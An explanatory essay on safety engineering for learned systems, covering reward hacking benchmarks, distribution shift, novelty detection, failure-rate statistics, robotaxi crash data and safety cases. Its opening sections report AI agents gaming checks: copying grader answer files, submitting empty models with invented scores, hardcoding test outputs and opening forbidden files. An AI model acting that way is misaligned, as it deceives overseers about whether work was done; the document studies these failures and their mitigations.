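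Another problem on the list is *reward hacking*, in which the agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. A cleaning robot that earns rewards for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. The other three are supervision that is impractical to give often, damage done while the agent explores, and inputs unlike the training data.

### Shortcuts in current language models

Reward hacking is now common in *AI agents*, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools on their own. Developers often train them with rewards from automatic checks, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models data-processing tasks that they could complete either honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records. It instead found a file of precomputed answers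 meant for the grading program and copied them, which took two commands instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to submit a trained model and its scores. It read the checking program, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero used such shortcuts in 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning, used them in 0.6%. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. However, Thaman found differences in the same direction among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When he made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts, all 13 models used the shortcuts more often.

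*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, so that a program could record every use of them. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for ten kinds of work, including mathematics and protein design. In one task, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the photograph's metadata point to a file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the reference to the file, but trying to open the file counts as cheating. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs and opened them with its next command.

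Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks in which honest success was impossible. Each task had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification, but also that they would accept the work once all tests passed.

| Study | Agents | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
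| Thaman | 13 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Roth and colleagues | 12 | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Phan and colleagues | 9 | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok 4.7) |
| Ozer and Nti | 7 | 0% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) | 100% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) |

These figures do not form a trend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, warns against pooling rates of reward hacking, because they depend on the tasks and on the software around the model. Even within one benchmark, by Phan and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of board games. The researchers caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

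*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That looks premature, because *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, compared with half of all runs for an OpenAI model. *Coding or Cheating?*, Roth and colleagues, and Thaman all found more shortcuts on tasks that were harder to do honestly, which are the tasks people have most reason to want help with.

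None of these tasks could injure anyone, but the same behavior could make a dangerous program look safe. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed one of Ozer and Nti's contradictory tests by adding a line that returned the expected answer only for that test's input. An agent that did this with the train doors could pass the tests at 2.9 and 3.1 km/h and still leave the doors unlocked at 80 km/h.

### What security controls can reach

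An information-security team would find little to fix in most of these cases, as with the chatbot that flattered the manic patient. Melanoma classifier A misses 40 cancers because its training penalized missed cancers and false alarms equally, and the robot breaks the vase because its reward did not account for the vase.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the car industry's hazard analysis and threat analysis to the same camera software. Both analyses include failure in unfamiliar conditions, but in the threat analysis an attacker causes it by putting an unfamiliar object in front of the car.

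Access controls help against some reward hacking. Thaman cut the average rate of reward hacking from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of successful work, by measures that included blocking access to the grader's files and checking each step. But the person who sets the permissions has to know which files reveal the answer, and many shortcuts don't require access to a forbidden file. Ozer and Nti counted 467 episodes of cheating. In 27 the agent edited the test file, which a read-only setting would have prevented. In the other 440 it rewrote its own program to pass the bad test, which file permissions could not prevent because the agent's job was to write that program.

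When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests and that the agent should report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes. Much of the cheating therefore seems to have happened because the original instructions didn't say which requirement took priority. Even so, the agents should have explained the conflict clearly in more than the 30% of cheating episodes in which they did. Adding an instruction also doesn't always prevent cheating. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or asked the agent to do its own work in tasks without any contradiction, cheating often fell but did not stop, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work.

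## Defined conditions and what happens outside them

The 1998 definition requires safety only under defined conditions. For a self-driving vehicle, engineers call these conditions the *operational domain*, while ISO (2022) calls them the *operational design domain* in its international standard ISO 21448. The conditions can concern place, time and weather, as well as the vehicle itself, such as its speed or the range of its sensors.

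Suppose a system is meant to drive only on motorways, by day and in good weather. Its developers can ignore traffic lights and pedestrian crossings. They collect motorway data, test on motorways and may find, say, one serious error in ten million kilometres. They cannot infer from that figure how the car would behave in a town, or on the same motorway in fog. The car might cope, but nobody has given a reason to expect it to. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims are conditional on the domain, and that nobody can assume they hold outside it.

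The domain is harder to write down for a component that works on images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Their domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft on a normal approach, which they define by ranges of distance and angle. Only 64% of an existing set of 12,212 training images fell within those ranges, and they discarded the rest before training. They also point out that engineers mostly use machine learning because nobody can specify the domain well enough to do without it.

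### Functional insufficiencies and misuse

A car can be dangerous even inside its domain and with every part working, because of the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers. In one of ISO's examples, emergency braking software on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the software's inaccurate recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign and the scene led to the mistake. The same car may have passed thousands of other signs without braking. An insufficiency can also be in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign and the car therefore cannot respond to it properly.

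The standard also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have expected. Misuse is direct if it can set off the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on the motorway system in a town and it drives past a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free system. An accident then happens only if the software steers wrongly and any camera monitoring the driver fails to detect the sleep or respond to it. The Mustang Mach-E driver who was looking at the navigation screen is another example of indirect misuse.

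The manufacturer has to analyse misuse it could foresee, so misuse is not purely the driver's responsibility. The standard excludes deliberate tampering, use intended to cause harm, and cybersecurity threats, which have a separate standard.

### Distribution shift

A learned component also depends on the conditions that its training data happened to contain, which often nobody has written down. *Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the training data and the data the component receives in use. The National Academies committee describes three causes.

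The first is a gap in coverage. A car may be in a part of its domain that the training data barely included. For instance, a model that learned stop signs from clear photographs has difficulty with signs in harsh conditions.

Another cause is simulation. Developers often simulate scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record, such as a child running in front of a car, and the simulated scenes differ from real ones.

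Finally, cases that were rare in training can become common. The committee mentions medical imaging systems that developers train at a university hospital and then install in hospitals with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Suppose a model is wrong about 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If 1% of the cases at the first hospital are rare, its overall error rate is

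$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% \approx 1.2\%.$$

At a second hospital, where 20% of the cases are rare, it is

$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.20 \times 20\% = 4.8\%.$$

The error rate has quadrupled, although the model is as accurate on each kind of case as before. Rare cases account for about 83% of its errors at the second hospital, up from about 17% at the first. Someone could have predicted the 4.8% error rate from the separate error rates for each kind of case and the second hospital's mix of cases, but not from the overall figure of 1.2% alone.

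The example also shows why training tends to do less to reduce errors on rare cases. At the first hospital, halving the error rate on rare cases would lower the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Cutting the error rate on common cases from 1% to 0.8% would lower it by about 0.2 points, so minimising average loss favours the second change.

Hodge and colleagues describe changes like this as *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more or less frequent but the right answer to each stays the same. A blurred camera can cause it, as can a program that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. In a *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a class that the training data did not include, such as a disease nobody had described, so the model has no correct answer to choose from.

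### Detecting the unfamiliar

A system can react to leaving its domain only if something detects that it has left. The motorway system could compare its satellite position with a map and use its cameras to check for daylight, fog and rain. The National Academies committee warns that a detector that relies on a learned component, as the camera check would, will make its own errors.

Something like this may have happened with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. The system relies entirely on cameras, and other software is supposed to detect when their view is poor. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected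 three of the nine. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026 but has not yet established a defect.

Dario and colleagues put three checks on their runway detector, one after another:

1. Before the picture reaches the model, a program compares the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted ranges. These are fixed rules that engineers can verify. But the data set had no information about the weather, so the program could not enforce the requirement for clear conditions.
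2. A second program measures the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges. It rejects the picture if any of the four values is extreme compared with the training images.
3. After the model has processed the picture, a third program compares some of the model's internal values with those it produced when it was right. Values far from all of these suggest an error.

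Stricter checks produce more false alarms. If each of the four measurements in the second check rejected 1% of ordinary pictures, independently of the others, the check would reject about 3.9% of them. It could still miss a vehicle parked on the runway, since the picture might have normal brightness and edges. To detect the vehicle, a detector has to take account of what is in the picture, and researchers usually use a trained network for this.

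A common method uses the network's *features*, the list of numbers $z$ that it computes from an image just before choosing a label. From the training images, the researchers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary within classes. They then score a new image by its distance from the nearest class:

$$s = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

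If the score is above some threshold, the detector reports the image as new.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, which here is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen dog image higher than a randomly chosen image from the familiar classes. The result was 53.7%, where guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. The National Academies committee likewise calls deep learning systems "lazy" because they learn only what their training task requires.

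Other detectors flag images when the network is unsure of the label. These detectors can flag a familiar image that is hard to label, such as a blurred cat, and miss a new one that the network confidently mislabels, such as a dog labelled "cat". Choosing the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average in experiments with larger networks. But Li and colleagues needed examples of the new images to choose those features, and the features that best revealed one kind of novelty made the detector worse at finding others.

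Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed. That may be too harsh for safety purposes, where novelty matters mostly because it leads to mistakes. Dario and colleagues note that a model can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one, and they judge their third check by whether it catches errors. A network's uncertainty may be a fair sign of error even if it is a poor sign of novelty, but it does not help when the network is confident and wrong.

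Published scores can also be misleading. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested detectors that developers fit with the help of example images from outside the training classes. In one test, the examples came from the same source as the new images the detector had to find. In the other, they came only from different sources, as they would in practice. These are the average AUROCs for detectors that apply a linear rule to a network's features, alongside a simple score that needs no examples of novelty:

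| Network's training images | No examples | Examples from the same source | Examples from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.13% | 98.91% | 91.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.84% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

Most of the apparent gain came from recognising the source of the images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the fitted detector did worse than an unfitted one once the source changed. Lee and Kang found no such inflation when developers used a designated validation set to tune only a single number, as is common practice.

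Even good results leave many errors. *RankOOD* (2025) reports the second-best result in its comparison on CIFAR-100, apparently for new images quite unlike the familiar ones. The AUROC was 83.63%, and with the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified 47.44% of the other. Papers differ in which group they hold at 95%, so the detector either accepted nearly half the new images as familiar or flagged nearly half the familiar ones as new.

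Engineers can write rules for a model's output instead of using a learned detector. Yang and Wang (2025) did this in *Taming Silent Failures* for a simulated car's pedestrian-detection model. Their rule was that the model must report any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the model broke this rule 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the rule-based monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the model had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% per run. It did much better than the learned detectors, but its problem was easier because the researchers knew which object mattered and what could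 go wrong with it.

The National Academies committee sees a paradox in collecting training data for a novelty detector. Once developers have examples of something new, they will usually want to train the main model on them, and the examples are then no longer new to it. Developers can instead vary known objects, for instance by changing the height, colour and speed of other vehicles, and keep some variations back for testing. But the error rate on those tests is valid only if the novelties the developers thought of resemble the ones the system will encounter later, and nobody can check that before release.

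### Novelty inside the domain

A car that is driven only on motorways in daylight can still meet something unexpected. The committee uses the term *open worlds* for environments where new kinds of objects, vehicles or diseases turn up even within the defined conditions. The pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards in Phoenix is probably an example, because a map and a weather report would not have revealed anything unusual.

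Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to separate three cases. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it because it appears in only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. Checking whether a sign is inside the domain can at best catch the first case.

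A car can sometimes respond safely to an object it cannot identify. The committee suggests that a car which cannot identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down, move closer and perhaps turn up its headlights. If the object is new and looks capable of moving, the car should give it plenty of room. A category for unknown objects is not enough, since Uber's software in Tempe had one and used it to predict that Elaine Herzberg would stay where she was.

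### A model that takes any request

A public chatbot receives questions about tax, chest pain and car repair through the same text box, so it is not obvious what its defined conditions could be. The nearest equivalent in ISO 21448 is a fully automated car (Level 5 on the industry's scale of driving automation), whose domain the standard lists as "unlimited". Hodge and colleagues note that such a car's domain is the whole world. A claim that the car is safe therefore has to cover every situation that could arise, and nobody could collect enough evidence for that.

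Developers could try to set conditions through terms of use, for example by stating that a chatbot is not for medical advice. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but by its logic a medical question would then be misuse, and the developer would still have to deal with it if it was foreseeable. Given OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, conversations like the one the manic patient in England had are foreseeable.

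Conditions are easier to define for a product that contains the model. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can specify the patients, the type of letter and the doctor who checks it. Khlaaf and Myers West propose something similar when they ask for a separate assessment of each use. Developers can also restrict what the model can do rather than what people can ask. For example, ordinary software can let an agent read a calendar but stop it from sending messages or spending money. But such limits do little to prevent harms that come from the conversation itself.

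For the public chatbot, the developer can then make only narrower claims, such as how often the model recognises a delusion in conversations of a specified kind. These claims have defined conditions, but the developer cannot make users stay within them. The test conversations may therefore not resemble real ones, just as a novelty detector's test images may not resemble the unexpected inputs it will later receive.

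### How much of this is specific to AI

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Braunschweig and German industry, argue that people blame AI for too much. By AI they mean software whose inferences people have not completely defined, which includes every learned component. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open environment. Developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, other people are unpredictable, and sensors are noisy and cannot see round corners. A car with entirely hand-written software would have the same problems.

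Their example is a car passing a row of parked vehicles just as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. If the car is going too fast to stop in time, the insufficiency is that its specification did not mention hidden areas that might contain people. Engineers can discover this before anyone has chosen the kind of software, and can then require the car to respond to pedestrians it cannot yet detect. A requirement specific to machine learning, that the training data must include labelled hidden areas, follows only afterwards.

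They consider three features specific to AI. The first is that the models are opaque. A model can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, so engineers cannot inspect its workings as they would inspect ordinary code, or explain why it gave a particular answer. The second is that a slight change in the input can greatly change the output, which attackers can also exploit. The third is the properties of data sets, such as labels and how well the examples cover the possible inputs. They conclude that engineers should do as much of the safety analysis as possible without reference to the technology, and then add the parts that only AI needs. In reply to Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks" the traditional engineering process, they say that the open environment also breaks it.

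This fits several of the accidents described above. In Tempe, design decisions about goals and histories contributed heavily to the crash. Low sun can dazzle a camera regardless of which software processes its images. Programmers who had never thought of a pickup travelling backwards would not have written a rule for it.

The argument is weaker for finding the gaps. A reviewer can read hand-written rules and notice that none mentions vehicles under tow, but finding the same gap in a network usually requires testing for it. Opacity therefore makes the open environment harder to deal with. Learning also creates errors that a programmer would be unlikely to make, such as treating snow as evidence of a bear. Pavlitska and colleagues write that neural networks can assign high confidence to physically impossible things, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They distinguish limitations that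 come from poor data, which developers can often fix, from those inherent in the networks, which are harder to remove.

Learned systems can also fail in a closed environment. The National Academies report describes racing drones, trained with reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions easily beat the drones. The openness of the world cannot explain this result, because a racetrack has no pedestrians and almost no weather, and the people coped with the same change.

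The comparison with hand-written software is also somewhat artificial for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, because nobody can write a program that does them nearly as well. Without learned components, far fewer automated cars would be exposed to the difficulties of open roads. Nolte and colleagues are still right about the order of work, because the requirement to slow down beside parked cars is the same whatever software controls the brakes. But that requirement does not specify how accurate a network must be at finding hidden areas, and the group acknowledges that further research is needed to turn safety goals for a whole vehicle into targets for its learned components.

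## Evidence that a learned component is safe enough

The expectation in the 1998 definition needs evidence to support it, and the rarer failures have to be, the more evidence it takes.

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, such as steering, each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures.

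| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

Failures that endanger nobody don't count towards these limits. A steering system that refuses to start in the garage has failed, but not dangerously.

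### Trials without a failure

The most direct evidence is a long run of trials in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If $p$ is large, a clean record is unlikely. The value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance satisfies $e^{-pn} = 0.05$, which gives

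$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. This means that if the true rate were higher than that limit, the component would pass all $n$ trials less than 5% of the time.

Showing a failure rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour, the threshold for level 4, takes $3/10^{-8}$, or 300 million, hours without a failure. One machine running continuously would take about 34,000 years, and 10,000 machines would take more than three years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million hours. A system with a true rate of $10^{-8}$ has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 million hours without a failure, and even a system with a tenth of that rate has only a 74% chance.

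The calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other. Thirty video frames of the same pedestrian, for example, are not independent trials. The bound also does not apply to attacks, because attackers choose their inputs.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

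$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. The shortcut $3/n$ gives the same answer. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs many more miles. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at that rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The required mileage also depends on the benchmark. Koopman and Widen cite later figures of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. By the $3/n$ rule, a fleet would need to drive 222 million miles without a death to match the first and 576 million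 to match the second.

### Confidence before testing

Railways don't test a door controller for 34,000 years, because its program is simple enough to check directly. The controller described earlier compares the train's speed with 3 km/h, so an engineer can read the whole program in a minute, and a mathematical proof can cover every possible speed, including those nobody tested. IEC 61508 accordingly sets numerical targets for random hardware failures and separately requires methods for preventing design mistakes.

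Nolte and colleagues describe the result in the language of Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Disciplined engineering justifies a strong belief that a system is safe, and testing then confirms or refutes it. Suppose the door controller either has no serious design error or has one that causes a dangerous failure every 100,000 hours. If review and proof leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error, the average failure rate from this source is

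$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-8} \text{ per hour},$$

which is the threshold for level 4, before anyone has run a test. The weak point is the 1 in 1,000, because it is a judgement. A company can follow every step that the standard prescribes for level 4 without showing that its software fails that rarely.

Engineers have much less to review in a neural network, because they cannot check its numbers against a requirement one by one. The National Academies committee warns that traditional methods such as code analysis may not be sufficient for learned components. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a network has a serious error of the kind just described, and that without the error it would never fail. To reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000 by testing alone, they need about 690,000 hours without a failure, or 79 years on one machine. They need longer if the error causes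 failures less often.

Engineers can prove some things about networks. Imagine a single unit that multiplies one pixel's brightness by 3, subtracts twice the brightness of another, and answers "pedestrian" if the result is positive. For brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.3, the result is 1.8. If each can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is

$$3 \times 0.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.3,$$

so no change of that size can alter the answer. One calculation has covered infinitely many pictures.

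Such proofs become much harder as networks grow. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. An exact proof may have to consider both possibilities for every unit, and 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Verification programs can exclude many combinations at once or use rougher bounds, but rougher bounds sometimes fail to prove true claims. In 2025 the National Academies committee reported that these methods cover only narrow classes of changes to an image and do not scale to large, deep networks. Developers of such networks therefore have to rely on testing. The committee also found that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to deliberately altered images.

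Faster verification programs would not make up for the lack of a written description of a pedestrian. The calculation above proves only that the unit keeps giving the same answer, not that the answer is right.

### Risk and ignorance

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety in machine learning as reducing both the risk of serious harm and *epistemic uncertainty* about it. Calculating a risk requires known probabilities, whereas epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge could reduce, even if that knowledge is impractical to get. A noisy camera, by contrast, causes uncertainty that remains however many pictures the developers collect.

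Suppose a diagnostic program misdiagnoses 2 of 100 patients with a common disease and none of 3 patients with a rare one. The estimated error rates are 2% and 0%, but the second estimate is much less certain because it is based on only three patients. If the true error rate for the rare disease were 63%, the program would still diagnose all three patients correctly about 5% of the time, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. With 95% confidence, we can therefore say only that the error rate is at most 63% for the rare disease, compared with about 6% for the common one. By Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition, the program has a serious safety problem with the rare disease despite making no errors in the sample.

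They trace this kind of ignorance partly to distribution shift and partly to gaps in the training data, where the model's answers depend more on its design than on evidence. An average error rate can also mislead people who use a model only a few times. If a model with a 1% error rate is used on ten patients, it will be right about all of them or wrong about at least one, which is 10%.

The definition doesn't specify how much extra risk is worth accepting for less uncertainty, so it cannot rank a system that is known to fail once in 10,000 uses against one that probably fails once in 20,000 but might fail once in 1,000. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists would express risk and uncertainty as a single probability. Separating them still seems useful, because more data can show whether the second system is dangerous but cannot make the first one safer.

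Engineers can also be uncertain whether their own argument shows that a safety claim holds. Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, as summarised by Nolte and colleagues, call this *assurance uncertainty*. It results from unpredictable surroundings, imperfect sensors and the complexity of the system. For a learned component, engineers have to ask whether the data cover the possible inputs and whether good test scores support the claim.

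If the chance that reviewers of the door controller missed a serious design error is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000, the average failure rate is $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, twenty times the threshold for level 4, even though the software and test results are the same. Nolte and colleagues treat assurance uncertainty as part of the remaining risk, which engineers can reduce but never eliminate in an open world.

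### Robotaxi crash records

Driverless cars now provide far more direct evidence than they did in 2016. In 2025 the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a comparison by Waymo's researchers that covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

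Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares its cars with human drivers in five urban areas, counting every crash regardless of fault. By June 2026 the cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles. The company publishes the reductions in crashes, and the approximate number of crashes and the intervals can be calculated from them.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
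| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human figures as exact. The count of serious crashes also depends on police reports, because Waymo marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get a report in time.

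*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. The researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. With so few crashes, the estimate is subject to chance, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

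The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's own page reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any city. The two comparisons cover different periods and different crashes, so the figure for a single city depends heavily on which crashes researchers count and over what period.

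The remaining biases run in both directions. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, which makes those drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo benefits because its cars often drive empty, leaving fewer people to injure, and because the IIHS study included no freeway driving, which accounts for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used crashes from all American operators to measure how much empty cars lower the share of crashes that injure someone. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much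 as injury crashes. That is good evidence that empty seats explain only part of the improvement.

Jang also found that in at least 20 of 112 driverless crashes in which an airbag deployed, the operator's written account did not mention the airbag. Researchers who relied on those accounts alone would underestimate how serious the crashes were.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as the competent and careful driver in the UN rule. Koopman and Widen warn that modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking could mask a computer's poor driving. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this concern by comparing the robotaxis with recent car models. Across 25 million miles, the robotaxis had 86% fewer property damage claims and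 90% fewer injury claims.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. The 2013 national rate implies about three deaths over that distance. Even one death in a crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it, would raise the upper limit on the estimated death rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09.

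The national rate may also be the wrong comparison. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Waymo has tried to get around the shortage of data by simulating fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the simulations reproduce the road and the other people on it.

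More miles would not resolve every doubt about safety. Much of Waymo's total comes from software versions it no longer uses. Koopman and Widen point out that because all its cars run the same driving software, a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone withdrew it. A low overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault, such as the one behind Waymo's recall over school buses. The record covers the whole service, including its maps and the people who advise the cars remotely, so it is weak evidence of how often any one learned component fails.

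### A small safety case

Waymo says it uses tests and a safety case, not these crash statistics, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. A safety case is the structured argument, described earlier, that a system is safe for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. A newer approach, Assurance 2.0, adds *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

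Imagine a driverless shuttle that carries visitors between two hospital buildings at walking pace, in daylight only. The main claim is that it is acceptably safe on this route. The engineers first make this more exact by adopting the regulator's limit of one collision with a person per million trips. They then break it down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The shuttle can stop in time for anyone its camera software detects. In brake tests on wet ground, it always did.
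- The software misses at most 1 in 10,000 people who step into its path. In 30,000 staged crossings it missed nobody, which by the $3/n$ rule supports that limit.
- The shuttle runs only in daylight and on its route. Reviewers have checked the short program that enforces this.

Hospital records show that someone steps in front of a shuttle on about 1 trip in 100. The expected number of collisions is therefore at most

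$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

per trip, which just meets the target.

A reviewer now notices that none of the 30,000 crossings involved a wheelchair. This is a defeater, because the software may never have learned to recognise one. The engineers stage 3,000 crossings with wheelchair users and again see no misses, but this supports a limit of only 1 in 1,000. If 1 person in 100 on the path uses a wheelchair, the overall limit on misses becomes

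$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1.09}{10{,}000},$$

or 1.09 collisions per million trips. The safety case narrowly fails, although the software has not missed anybody. The limit for wheelchair users is also ten times the limit for everyone else, which Koopman and Widen would count as a separate problem. The engineers can stage 27,000 more crossings with wheelchairs or change the design, for example by adding a second kind of sensor.

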